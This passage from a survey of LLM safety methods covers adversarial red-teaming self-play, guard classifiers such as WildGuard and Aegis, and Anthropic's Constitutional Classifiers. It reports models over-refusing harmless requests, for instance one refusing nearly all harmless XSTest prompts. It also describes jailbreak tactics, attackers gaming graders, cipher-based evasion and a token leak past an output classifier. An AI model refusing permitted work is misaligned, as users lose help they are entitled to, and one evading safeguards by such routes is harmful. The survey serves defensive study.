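| WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| Disguised HarmBench attacks that succeeded | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
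| DAN attacks that succeeded | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| Harmless jailbreak-style prompts answered | 99.2% | 98.8% | 96.9% |

Changing attacks helped against the first two sets but made no difference against DAN. Among adaptive attackers, PAIR's success rate halved, from 21.8% to 10.8%, but the rate for X-Teaming, which plans an attack over several messages, fell only from 76% to 66%. The defender had trained only on single messages, which may explain why it gained so little against X-Teaming.

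Self-RedTeam took 44–48% longer to train than the defender alone when neither version included the ordinary answers. When both included them, training took almost the same time on Llama 3.1 8B, about three and a half hours.

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) object to using one model as both attacker and defender. They argue that a defender that can write harmful attacks when prompted is itself unsafe. Their method, AdvGame, trains two separate models. For the Llama experiments, they had to use an attacker with its refusals removed because the normal model declined to write attacks.

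They also object to making the attacker's reward the exact opposite of the defender's, because an attacker could then win by provoking gibberish, which is neither a useful answer nor a good refusal. In AdvGame, the attacker has to make the defender treat a harmful request as harmless or a harmless one as harmful. Paulus and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B became more resistant to attacks while keeping or improving its general ability. Self-RedTeam's gains show that a shared model can still improve despite their objection to it.

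### Narrow attacks

Rewarding an attacker only for success gives it little incentive to vary its attacks. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks ended up using the same tactic. In Self-RedTeam, no tactic accounted for more than 30%, because the defender learned to resist each one and the attacker had to switch to others.

MART's target changes too, but its attacker learns by imitating past successes, and its selection doesn't reward variety. Rainbow Teaming protects variety more directly, but its grid isn't enough without a filter for similar wording. Removing the filter raised the success rate from 92% to 99%, but the search reused effective prompts across cells, and a measure of the prompts' overlap, where 1 means identical wording, rose from 0.42 to 0.79. The categories are also fixed in advance, so the search won't cover risks that nobody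 listed.

Amazon's diversity score did not stop the competing teams from narrowing their attacks either. Attackers found it easier to provoke insecure code than malicious code or explanations, and in the later tournaments most concentrated on insecure code. The score rewarded different wording, which a team could produce while pursuing the same goal. Goyal and colleagues suggest a score that falls if a team neglects one of the goals.

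### Judges that make mistakes

All these methods depend on a judge, and training can exploit the judge's errors. MART used the same safety reward model to select training data and to measure the result. Based on that model's scores, unsafe answers on the team's test set fell by 85%, which is the headline figure. Human raters found a smaller fall of about 54%, from 17.2% to 8.0%.

Rainbow Teaming's judge compares answers instead of scoring them, but it can still pick the wrong one. In a separate cybersecurity experiment, automated judges classified every attack in the final grids as successful, while human experts agreed on 80–94% of them, depending on the target.

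Amazon used human annotators for part of the judging, but they often disagreed. All three gave the same verdict in 73% of conversations, and their agreement beyond chance was only 0.385 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The code analyser also raises false alarms, and each one counted as a win for the attacker. Attackers could therefore have improved their scores by learning to elicit safe code that the analyser flags.

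Liu and colleagues checked for this problem by training Qwen2.5-7B with a different judge, Qwen3Guard, and testing it with WildGuard. WildJailbreak's attacks succeeded 86.4% of the time before training and 44.1% after, compared with 48.9% after training with WildGuard. The improvement evidently didn't come only from fitting the model to the classifier that scored the test.

### Targets that refuse too much

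A defender can beat almost any attacker by refusing everything. MART discourages this by setting a helpfulness threshold for the responses it trains on. In one example, a flat refusal scored 0.91 for safety but only 0.27 for helpfulness, so the team left it out of the training data. Rainbow Teaming has no such safeguard, because its tuning data consists entirely of attacks and refusals. After tuning, helpfulness on ordinary requests fell slightly, from 0.518 to 0.513 on a reward model's scale. Samvelyan and colleagues did not test harmless prompts written like jailbreaks. Ai2's model often refused such prompts when its tuning data included no harmless examples of this kind.

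Adversarial Arena penalised teams for lost utility, but the tuned Mistral model was a separate experiment. Its refusal rate on malicious requests could be higher partly because it refuses more security questions of any kind.

Liu and colleagues tested LLM-LAT, another safety-tuning method, on Llama 3.1 8B. It stopped nearly all harmful answers, but the share of harmless XSTest questions the model answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4%. With Self-RedTeam, the share was about 95%. The attacker's disguised harmless prompts probably account for much of the difference, because they make refusing everything a losing strategy. Letting the model reason privately before answering also helped, raising the share of harmless jailbreak-style prompts that Llama answered from 53% to 94%.

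*The Alignment Waltz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains two models to cooperate rather than compete. One model answers the user, and the other reviews the answer for both harm and needless refusal. If the reviewer finds either, it explains the problem and the first model tries again. During training, the reviewer earns a reward when its advice improves the answer. Unsafe answers to WildJailbreak's attacks fell from 39.0% to 4.6%, and refusals of harmless prompts on another benchmark, OR-Bench, fell from 45.3% to 9.9%. The reviewer is still used after training, so an attacker has to get past both models, but the developer has to run both.

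## WildGuard and NVIDIA's guard models: classifiers and their training data

Llama Guard scored the prompts in Rainbow Teaming's grid, and WildGuard labelled the answers that Self-RedTeam learned from. A consistent mistake in a guard model like these affects both the chatbots it checks and the models that researchers tune on its labels.

### From taxonomy to verdict

A team that builds a guard model starts with a risk *taxonomy*, a list of categories such as violence, self-harm and fraud. It collects prompts and responses, labels each one safe or unsafe, often with a category, and then tunes a language model on these examples. The guard model receives a conversation, usually together with the taxonomy, and outputs a short verdict, such as "unsafe" and a category.

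Meta introduced this design in 2023 with Llama Guard, a tuned version of its 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. *Llama Guard* (2023) reports that the model matched or beat existing moderation tools on two public tests after training on a fairly small dataset. Because the taxonomy is part of the prompt, a developer can change its categories without retraining the model. Meta published the model's weights but not its full training data, so other teams had to build their own datasets.

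### WildGuard's 92,000 examples

Ai2 released WildGuard in 2024 along with its data, WildGuardMix, which has 86,759 training examples and a test set of 5,299 items with human labels. The training examples come from five kinds of source:

| Source | Training examples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic adversarial prompts | 40,356 | 46.5% |
| Synthetic vanilla prompts | 31,523 | 36.3% |
| Prompts from older annotator-written datasets | 9,491 | 10.9% |
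| Examples built around hard-to-classify responses | 3,501 | 4.0% |
| Prompts from real chatbot conversations | 1,888 | 2.2% |

About 87% of the examples are therefore synthetic. Rao and colleagues made the prompts much as Ai2 made those in WildJailbreak. They included harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones and used the same method to disguise requests. For 17,821 prompts, they collected one refusal and one compliant response by adding an instruction to refuse or comply. GPT-4 labelled the responses, and the team reclassified any that did not match the instruction.

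People then checked 500 of GPT-4's labels. Their majority vote agreed with GPT-4 on 92% of the labels for harmful prompts and 95% for refusals, but only 82% for harmful responses. The labels for real conversations are probably worse, because they came from OpenAI's moderation tool, which had an F1 of only 0.121 for harmful prompts on WildGuard's test set. Some of the real prompts labelled harmless are therefore probably harmful.

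WildGuard's training data included some 75,000 synthetic examples and fewer than 2,000 real prompts. When the team left out the real prompts, the model's F1 fell by 10.3 points on ToxicChat, a test set of prompts from real chatbot users, so the synthetic examples evidently could not replace them.

### Why refusals need their own label

WildGuard takes a prompt and a response and predicts whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. A harm label can't show whether a response is a refusal, as the example of killing a Python process showed.

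Rao and colleagues tested how well harm labels detect refusals by treating every response that Llama Guard 2 labelled safe as a refusal. On responses to XSTest's alarming-sounding prompts, this method had an F1 of 0.641, even though Llama Guard 2 scored 0.908 for detecting harm. For detecting refusals, a list of refusal phrases scored 0.710, WildGuard 0.928 and GPT-4 0.981.

Many of the hard cases are answers that comply but include warnings or caveats. An early version of the classifier often mislabelled these, so the team had GPT-4 write more of them for the training data. Training on the three tasks together also helped, as WildGuard had an average F1 of 0.824 on public tests of harmful response detection, compared with 0.764 for a model trained only on that task.

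### Direct and disguised requests

Rao and colleagues compared guards on the prompts in their own test set. The table gives the F1 for detecting harmful prompts, and it includes one of NVIDIA's Aegis guards, which the next part describes:

| Guard | Vanilla prompts | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation tool | 0.163 | 0.068 |
| Llama Guard | 0.705 | 0.326 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.856 | 0.461 |
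| Aegis Defensive | 0.820 | 0.745 |
| GPT-4 | 0.934 | 0.816 |
| WildGuard | 0.917 | 0.855 |

The two Llama Guards' scores fell by about 40 points when the requests were disguised, while WildGuard's fell by six. Much of WildGuard's advantage came from the synthetic jailbreaks in its training data. Without them, its score on adversarial prompts fell to 0.771.

WildGuard classified responses less accurately than prompts. On responses to adversarial prompts, its F1 was 0.684, compared with 0.736 for GPT-4. Human annotators also agreed least about whether responses were harmful, so inconsistent labels may account for part of the lower score.

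When tested as a filter for Tulu 2, an open chat model, WildGuard cut the success rate of WildJailbreak's attacks from 79.8% to 2.4%, and it caused only one of 250 harmless jailbreak-style prompts to be refused. With Llama Guard 2 as the filter, 53.1% of the attacks still succeeded. The test favored WildGuard because Ai2 disguised the test attacks by the same method as the attacks in WildGuard's training data.

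### NVIDIA's Aegis data

NVIDIA has built guard models that developers can use as rails in NeMo Guardrails. For content safety, it relied more on human annotators than Ai2 did. In *AEGIS*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2024) took prompts from a public Anthropic dataset and generated responses with a Mistral model. Twelve annotators labelled about 26,500 examples, with at least three annotations per example, and agreed about 74% of the time.

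Annotators could mark an ambiguous example "Needs Caution" instead of labeling it safe or unsafe. The team then tuned two versions of Llama Guard on 11,000 examples. Aegis Defensive treats "Needs Caution" as unsafe, and Aegis Permissive treats it as safe.

In Rao and colleagues' filter test, 12.4% of attacks on Tulu 2 succeeded with Aegis Defensive, compared with 32.7% with Aegis Permissive. But the defensive version also caused 16.0% of harmless jailbreak-style prompts to be refused, compared with 3.6% for the permissive one. Developers who download a guard model accept a similar tradeoff, often without knowing it.

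*AEGIS* also proposes using several guards together. For each message, an algorithm chooses one guard's verdict, and it learns from feedback which guards to trust. Its *regret* after T messages is

R(T) = E[ Σ loss(chosen guard) − Σ loss(best guard) ],

where both sums run over the messages and the best guard is the one with the lowest total loss in hindsight. With K guards, regret grows no faster than √(T log K), so the average regret per message shrinks towards zero. The guarantee only says that the combination will do about as well as its best member. It gives no protection against an attack that every guard misses.

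In *Aegis2.0*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) expanded the data to 34,248 examples, including known jailbreaks. They wanted a dataset that companies could use in products. WildGuardMix doesn't meet that need because GPT-4 wrote most of its training data and OpenAI restricts such use. About half of the Aegis2.0 examples are prompts alone. The other 17,368 include a model's response, and 5,200 of those responses are refusals that Google's Gemma 2 was prompted to write.

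The annotators had labelled whole conversations, so a harmful request followed by a proper refusal counted as unsafe. A guard trained on those labels to classify responses would learn to label refusals as harmful. NVIDIA therefore had three open models vote on the response whenever the annotators had labelled the conversation unsafe. Without these votes, the guard's F1 for harmful responses fell from 0.753 to 0.511 on WildGuard's test set.

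NVIDIA chose these three models and their instructions because the models' judgements correlated well with WildGuard's. Some of GPT-4's judgements may therefore have influenced the dataset through WildGuard, even though the dataset excludes GPT-4's text.

### Conversations that wander off topic

A bank's assistant may need to decline a harmless question. *CantTalkAboutThis* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues, 2024) presents a dataset for training models to do this, with the rules written in ordinary language instead of Colang.

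GPT-4 Turbo generated nearly all the data in four steps. It produced 60 scenarios in each of nine fields, such as health, banking and travel. It then wrote detailed instructions for an assistant in each scenario, followed by two conversations that followed those instructions, 1,080 in total. For each conversation, it wrote five *distractors*, which are messages meant to lead the assistant off topic. For example, after an assistant confirms a flight, the user asks how to get a pilot's licence. The correct response is a stock refusal. The team also made a version with the open model Mixtral so that companies could use the data commercially.

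NVIDIA tuned its own 43-billion-parameter model on the GPT-4 version and tested it on banking, which it had left out of the training data. Two experts also wrote 100 distractors by hand for 20 of the banking conversations. The table gives the F1 for detecting distractors:

| Model | Synthetic distractors | Human-written distractors |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA 43B before tuning | 0.337 | 0.179 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.815 | 0.675 |
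| NVIDIA 43B after tuning | 0.993 | 0.840 |

The tuned model caught 99% of the synthetic distractors but only 75% of the human-written ones. About two-thirds of GPT-4's distractors left the allowed subject, compared with a third of the human-written ones. Human writers more often stayed close to the subject and broke a rule about tone or the order of the conversation. A customer booking a flight to Miami might ask about the best beaches there, which is much harder to recognise as off topic than a request for a book recommendation.

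GPT-4 Turbo's score also fell on the human distractors, so these are harder in general, not just unfamiliar to the tuned model. The tuning still helped a great deal. The model tuned on the cheaper Mixtral data did slightly better on the human distractors, with an F1 of 0.870, although a fifth of its refusals were mistakes.

Topic data can also help a safety guard handle new categories. Ghosh and colleagues added it to Aegis2.0 and tested the guard on four categories outside its training taxonomy. F1 rose from 0.895 to 0.941 for medical advice and from 0.722 to 0.748 for financial advice. The test prompts were synthetic, so real requests might be harder.

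### A jailbreak detector without a language model's verdict

NVIDIA's jailbreak detector checks prompts only for signs of a jailbreak, not for whether the request is harmful. Galinkin and Sablotny (2024), in *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings*, turned each prompt into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and trained a conventional classifier on those numbers. Their best version uses the Snowflake embedding model and a random forest that combines the votes of 100 decision trees.

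The data contain 17,085 prompts, of which 1,580 are jailbreaks. Most of the jailbreaks were collected online, and the sources list only 126 machine-generated attacks, so this is the least synthetic of NVIDIA's datasets. The results vary enormously with the test:

| Test set | F1 | Jailbreaks missed | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out part of its own data | 0.833 | 21.9% | 0.9% |
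| JailbreakHub | 0.960 | 4.4% | 0.4% |
| ToxicChat | 0.283 | 81.3% | 0.2% |

Galinkin and Sablotny consider JailbreakHub the most realistic test. But it comes from the same source as most of the training data, and the detector did better on JailbreakHub than on its own held-out prompts, so some test prompts may well have appeared in training. On ToxicChat, the detector missed four in five jailbreaks, and the first version of Meta's PromptGuard did much better, with an F1 of 0.529. Galinkin and Sablotny found some wrong labels in ToxicChat, but hardly enough to explain the gap. They did not measure latency.

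### Guards that read a policy

The taxonomy in Llama Guard's prompt can be changed, but a guard may not follow the new one. *AdaGuard* (2026) notes that Alibaba's Qwen3Guard keeps its fixed categories even when it receives a different policy. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes a system that instead lets each request set which categories to check and how sensitive the check should be, from 0 to 1. A bank could use these settings to be strict about data leaks and relaxed about politics, but not to add a new rule such as a ban on financial advice.

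OpenAI released a more flexible kind of guard in October 2025. Its *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes two open-weight models that read a policy written by the developer, reason about whether a text breaks it, and label the text. The bank could write its rule in a paragraph and change it the same day, without collecting examples. The larger model has 117 billion parameters, with 5.1 billion active at a time, and needs one H100 GPU, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*. The smaller model has 21 billion parameters and is faster.

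Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that the larger model was correct 46.3% of the time on OpenAI's own test with multiple policies, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5. According to TechInformed, OpenAI says that classifiers trained on many labelled examples can still do better on some complex risks, and that delay and computation can make its own models impractical for checking every message. Policy-reading guards are therefore most useful for new rules that have no training data yet.

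Later models combine a policy with other features. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) has a built-in list of categories, such as hacking and privacy, and lets developers adjust them or add rules at run time. *AdaGuard* is trained to list which of the supplied rules a text breaks, so an application can tell the user why it refused.

A company with dozens of policies also has to choose the right one for each check. *Jev-Guard* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) arranges policies in a tree. Its model first finds the relevant branch, then classifies the text using the policies there. In the paper's own test on 7,033 cases, the model classified safety correctly 93.7% of the time and took 58 milliseconds on average. It chose the right branch 93.1% of the time, so in about one case in 14 it applied at least some wrong rules.

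### Making reasoning cheaper

Reasoning takes time because the guard has to write it out before giving a verdict. A guard can give its verdict first and explain afterwards, which *RealGuard* (2026) treats as a separate class, but then the explanation can't improve the verdict. Several teams have instead trained guards to reason *latently*, using internal numerical states in place of written sentences.

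*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) builds on ARBITER, a guard that writes the best case that a prompt is harmless, then the best case that it is harmful, and then compares them. The paper's new model, LR-Guard, adds 32 special tokens to the prompt, eight for each case and 16 for the comparison. It processes all 32 tokens in one pass, whereas earlier latent guards compute their states one after another.

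The team trains LR-Guard so that its states at these tokens resemble ARBITER's states when ARBITER writes the corresponding text. They also train it to match the correct labels and ARBITER's confidence in them. Where ARBITER is wrong, the team omits its verdict and comparison. A separate part of the model learns to turn the states back into ARBITER's written reasoning, so that people can inspect a decision.

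Islam and colleagues measured the delay themselves on an H100 GPU:

| Output | Prompts at a time | ARBITER | LR-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 1 | 9,360 ms | 70 ms |
| Verdict and the phrases that caused it | 1 | 9,821 ms | 505 ms |
| The same, with written reasoning | 1 | included above | 2,800 ms |
| Verdict only | 50 | 558 ms | 25 ms |

ARBITER's delay of more than nine seconds would be too long for a chat, while users would hardly notice LR-Guard's 70 milliseconds. The headline 19-fold improvement is based on the comparison in the second row. Other latent guards report 9- to 13-fold gains over their own written-reasoning versions, but on different hardware and with different batch sizes.

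LR-Guard's written reasoning is less useful for auditing than it looks, because the model produces it after the verdict and is rewarded in training for matching what ARBITER wrote, not for describing its own decision. The hidden states do affect the verdict, though. Replacing them with states from a prompt with the opposite label generally lowered confidence in the correct answer.

It is also unclear from these results whether reasoning improves accuracy enough to justify using it. NVIDIA's guard trained on Aegis2.0, which gives its verdict without reasoning, had an F1 of 0.868 on the Aegis2.0 test and 0.821 on WildGuard's. ARBITER, trained on the same data, scored 0.872 and 0.842, and LR-Guard scored 0.880 and 0.829. WildGuard, which also does not reason, scored 0.889 on its own test, the same as LR-Guard trained on WildGuard's data. Islam and colleagues took most of the older scores from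 earlier papers, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 may come from the set-up.

### Scores on unfamiliar data

The choice of training data made a much larger difference. Islam and colleagues trained LR-Guard separately on three datasets and tested each version on all three. The table gives the F1 for harmful prompts:

| Trained on | Aegis2.0 test | WildGuardMix test | ToxicChat test |
|---|---|---|---|
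| Aegis2.0 | 0.880 | 0.829 | 0.704 |
| WildGuardMix | 0.823 | 0.889 | 0.693 |
| ToxicChat | 0.794 | 0.738 | 0.837 |

In every column, the version trained on that column's dataset scores best. It leads the next-best version by about six points on the first two tests and 13 on ToxicChat. Since the model and the training method were the same, the data must account for nearly all of this lead. The original guards show the same pattern. In Ghosh and colleagues' comparison, NVIDIA's guard beat WildGuard by five points on Aegis2.0 prompts, and WildGuard won by seven on its own prompts.

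Guards' advantage on their own datasets is partly legitimate. The datasets define harm differently, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge, so a guard trained on one definition will be marked wrong under another. In Islam and colleagues' comparison, the larger PromptGuard 2 had an F1 of only 0.085 on Aegis2.0, presumably because it is meant to detect jailbreak phrasing and most harmful requests in that dataset are direct. A developer whose rules differ from the training taxonomy will still see these disagreements as errors.

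A guard can also learn the style of a dataset's prompts instead of its definition of harm. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared guards on public benchmarks and on new prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, but its accuracy was 57.2 percentage points lower on the new prompts. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 5B lost only 6.5 points. The public prompts were openly harmful, while the new ones hid their purpose in surrounding context, so the drop reflects both greater difficulty and unfamiliarity. But difficulty alone doesn't explain why Qwen3Guard lost so much more than Granite Guardian on the same prompts.

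Alibaba's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) claims the best score on eight of 14 public English benchmarks. Qwen3Guard can treat borderline content as unsafe or as safe. The report's averages use whichever setting scored better on each benchmark, but a developer has to choose a setting before seeing the traffic.

In the most extreme example, *GuardNet* (2026) reports that a public detector, protectai-v2, had an F1 of 1.000 on a test that overlapped with public data and 0.000 on 200 prompts from another benchmark, JBB-Behaviors. The zero may be misleading, because JBB-Behaviors consists mainly of plainly worded requests, which may contain no prompt injection to detect. The perfect score is no more informative, because the detector could have been trained on some of the test data.

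Ai2 used the same method to disguise prompts in WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, so WildJailbreak is not a fully independent test of a model trained on WildGuardMix. Islam and colleagues describe it as out-of-domain for the version of LR-Guard trained on WildGuardMix, which detected 96.7% of WildJailbreak's jailbreaks. That result is weak evidence of how well the model would detect jailbreaks from other sources.

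## Constitutional Classifiers: from written rules to trained filters

WildGuard and NVIDIA's guard models are meant to recognise many kinds of harm. In early 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described a pair of classifiers that block only information that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Claude's own safety tuning is meant to handle other kinds of harm.

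*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic built classifiers that check Claude's inputs and outputs at run time. The team starts with a *constitution*, a written list of content the classifiers should block or allow. Language models then use the list to generate training examples for the classifiers.

The main target is the *universal jailbreak*, one prompting strategy that works on the great majority of harmful questions in a domain. A novice attempting a long technical project would need detailed answers to many questions and could not easily tell wrong answers from right ones, so a trick that works on one question in ten would be of little use. A universal jailbreak would effectively remove the model's safeguards.

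The team first tried tuning the model on attacks that had worked. The benefit did not carry over reliably from one setting to another, such as from ordinary text to code, so they turned to classifiers.

### Two lists

The constitution Anthropic published covers only chemical weapons. Its forbidden list is short, and its much longer permitted list includes school and household chemistry, everyday tasks such as planning a workout, and harmful requests unrelated to chemistry, such as writing a phishing scam.

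The classifier's written rules permit phishing scams. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to write them, but it relies on safety tuning to make Claude refuse. If the classifier also had to catch them, the boundary it had to learn would be vaguer.

Some permitted entries reuse wording from the forbidden list. Both lists include "release systems", for example, but the permitted ones are for computer programs. These entries serve the same purpose as WildJailbreak's harmless lookalikes.

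### From the lists to training data

Anthropic uses a *helpful-only* model, one trained to be helpful but not to refuse, to write the examples because an ordinary Claude model would decline to write the harmful ones. The helpful-only model writes queries for every category in the constitution, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them.

Another language model removes accidental refusals, which even a helpful-only model sometimes produces. If a refusal stayed in the data labeled as a harmful answer, the classifier could learn to flag refusals. NVIDIA had to solve a similar problem in Aegis2.0.

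The team then makes many versions of each text by rewording it, translating it, changing the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), disguising it with known jailbreak techniques, or combining several of these changes. Each version keeps the original label because the meaning stays the same.

Suppose the permitted list includes gardening advice. The model writes a question about when to prune roses, and the pipeline creates a French version, a rambling version and a version inside a role play, all labeled "harmless". Forbidden questions go through the same changes, so the classifier can't learn to separate harmful from harmless questions by French or role play alone.

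Anthropic takes each text's label from its category, whereas Ai2 had GPT-4 label WildGuard's responses after other models had written them. Anthropic can therefore easily cover a new kind of harm by editing the list of categories and running the pipeline again. But a text that strays from its category gets the wrong label, so it is very important to filter such texts out.

For the prototype, the team added attacks from automated red teaming. They prompted a helpful-only model with descriptions of known jailbreaks, and it outlined a conversation in stages, then wrote out each stage. Unlike MART, this method doesn't train the attacker, although successful attacks can serve as examples in later prompts.

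Many of the first attacks produced harmful text that did not answer the original question, and training on them made the classifiers worse. The team had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare each answer with one from an unguarded model, and kept only attacks whose answers overlapped enough. They balanced these attacks with a similar number of harmless questions about dangerous subjects. The attacks and harmless questions together generally made up less than 2% of the training examples.

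The later, deployable version left this material out because the team found that the "harmless" questions in it, which were too close to the forbidden categories, added noise.

Both versions also trained on pools of ordinary harmless text. Anthropic collected this text from outside contractors instead of using its customers' conversations.

### Why the permitted list matters

Anthropic set each classifier's blocking threshold by checking how often it flagged harmless queries. If a poorly trained classifier gives high scores to many harmless queries, the threshold has to go up, and more attacks fall below it. A classifier that better recognizes harmless queries can therefore reduce over-refusal, or catch more attacks at the same level of over-refusal.

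Sharma and colleagues tested this by training classifiers without the examples from the permitted list but with the same pool of ordinary text. Including the permitted examples improved robustness to jailbreaks by over 40%. Leaving out any one of the list's three groups also hurt, especially for the output classifier. Classifiers evidently don't learn where the boundary is from ordinary text alone, which matches Ai2's experience with WildJailbreak.

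Developers can also use the list to correct mistakes. In early experiments, the team found subjects that the classifier wrongly blocked, added them to the permitted list and retrained, which reduced false positives.

### The input classifier

The input classifier is a language model. Anthropic puts the user's whole input inside a template that describes the task and ends partway through a verdict on whether the conversation is harmful. The model then completes the verdict.

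It also flags any attempt to teach Claude a cipher or private code, whatever the coded message contains. The output classifier receives only Claude's answer, so it could not decode an answer written in a code that the user had explained in the prompt. As a result, a harmless cipher that someone invents for a puzzle may also be blocked.

### The output classifier

Claude streams its answers, and Anthropic's output classifier scores the text again after every token instead of checking a block at a time. The classifier stores its intermediate results, so it only has to process the newest token each time.

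The score comes from a small layer added to a language model. For an answer of T tokens, the training loss is

loss = λ × L(text) + Σ BCE(y, p(t)),

where the sum runs over every position t from 1 to T. The label y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. The classifier's estimate p(t) is the probability, judging from the first t tokens, that the complete answer is harmful. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, equals −log p(t) for a harmful answer and −log(1 − p(t)) for a harmless one, so a confident mistake costs the most. L(text) is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token. It discourages the model from losing its general knowledge of language, and λ sets its weight.

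Every position in an answer has the same label. If a harmful answer opens with a harmless sentence, a high score on that sentence still lowers the loss. The classifier therefore has to learn to predict whether an answer will become harmful, as well as judge the text so far.

At run time, one score above the threshold is enough to stop the answer, and later scores can't undo that. The team wanted training to reflect this, so they used the *running maximum*, which is the highest score so far. In these invented scores for a six-token answer, the threshold is 0.80:

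| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| Running maximum | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Decision | Continue | Continue | Continue | Continue | Stop | – |

The answer stops at the fifth token. The lower score for the sixth would come too late, because Claude has already stopped writing.

Now suppose the answer was harmless, so the stop was a mistake. The BCE terms add up to 3.14 with the separate scores and 4.66 with the running maximum, which counts the mistake at the fifth token again at the sixth. In a long answer, an early false alarm would count hundreds of times, which trains the classifier to give a high score only when it is confident.

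Training on the running maximum from the start can be unstable, because only the highest-scoring token so far affects the update at each position. The team therefore began with the separate scores and switched gradually:

p(t) = (1 − ω) × score(t) + ω × running maximum(t).

The weight ω starts at 0 and rises steadily to 1 three-quarters of the way through training.

A classifier could recognise a complete harmful answer and still stop it too late. Sharma and colleagues checked for this using the answers to 10,000 jailbreak attempts. Where the output classifier had blocked an attempt that the input classifier missed, they cut the answer at the point where the output classifier would have stopped it. A language model judged that 117 of the shortened answers (1.17% of all attempts) already contained harmful information.

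The sentence-completion method used for inputs was also somewhat more accurate for outputs, but Anthropic chose the added layer for outputs because it made streaming simpler.

### People against the prototype

Anthropic ran its first test through HackerOne, a company that manages rewards for finding security flaws, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. It invited 405 people, most of whom had some experience of jailbreaking, and about 183 actively took part over two months. They tried to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet, guarded by classifiers built from the same model, to answer ten forbidden questions.

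To grade the answers, the team had language models write a checklist for each question, based on an unguarded model's answers. A submitted answer passed if it covered at least half as many points as the average unguarded answer. Participants knew how the system was built, and for most of the programme they could revise a report once after learning which answers had passed.

Participants submitted 113 reports, and the team excluded 28, some because they attacked the wrong domain. No report answered all ten questions with half the detail of the unguarded model, though nine answered more than six. When the team required full detail, no report answered more than five questions, and the best participant answered six across all their reports combined.

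Sharma and colleagues estimated the total effort from usage logs, calibrated with the hours that 69 participants reported. Their average estimate is 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417, so the "over 3,000 hours" in the paper's summary is near the bottom of the range. Participants may have overstated their hours, which would make all these figures too high.

The result also depends on the choice of questions. At half detail, more than 30 reports answered the easiest question, but only four answered the hardest.

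Many of the best-scoring reports exploited the grading. Participants asked vaguer, more innocent questions and got long answers that happened to contain many of the checklist's terms. The team read some of these answers and judged them much less useful than an unguarded model's, so the checklist scores probably overstate how much dangerous information participants obtained.

One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the fault was in the software around the classifier. Although the output classifier had flagged the harmful text, the system could still send the user up to 128 more tokens, which a test of the classifier alone would not have revealed.

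The prototype's major weakness was over-refusal, as it would have refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A filter that strict should stop most attacks, so the test is good evidence that classifiers can resist skilled attackers for a long time, but not that a classifier usable in a product would.

### What each layer stopped

Sharma and colleagues later replayed a random tenth of the participants' prompts against different combinations of defences:

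| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None (helpful-only model) | About 16% |
| Safety tuning | About 14% |
| Safety tuning and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety tuning and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The first figure is low because participants had changed many questions so much that even an unguarded model gave no harmful answer. Safety tuning stopped few of the attacks that remained. The input classifier stopped most of them, and the output classifier stopped about three-quarters of those that got past it. Participants wrote these prompts to beat the whole system, so the replay doesn't measure how well each layer would resist an attacker who targeted that layer alone.

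### Do partial jailbreaks matter?

Willison (2025) objected on his blog to making a universal jailbreak the goal, arguing that a jailbreak that works on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps.

Sharma and colleagues in effect reply with a simple model of a project whose many steps must all succeed. They assume that each step succeeds 95% of the time when the attacker gets help in full detail and 50% of the time with half the detail. Based on the best participant, they assume the attacker gets full detail on 60% of steps and half the detail on the rest. The average chance of success per step is then 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50% = 77%. For a 50-step project, they estimate that the classifiers reduce the chance of success about 100,000-fold.

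The model's result depends heavily on the number of steps. With the same assumptions, a five-step project would succeed about 27% of the time with the classifiers and 77% without them, a much smaller reduction. The model also assumes that a failed step ends the project, but a real attacker could ask a follow-up question and try again. Sharma and colleagues present the model only as an illustration. Willison's objection is therefore stronger for projects that need only a few good answers than for the long projects Anthropic had in mind.

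### The deployable version

Anthropic then built a version that was practical to run. The company used a smaller model, wrote a much fuller list of permitted content, added more training data and more ways of altering each text, and reset the thresholds.

| | Prototype | Deployable version |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers built from | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model |
| Subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
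| Attackers | About 183 active people | 5,681 automated attempts |
| Result | No report answered all ten questions | Over 95% of attempts refused, against 14% without classifiers |
| Refusals on Claude.ai | About 44% of traffic | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers |
| Added inference compute | High | 23.7% |

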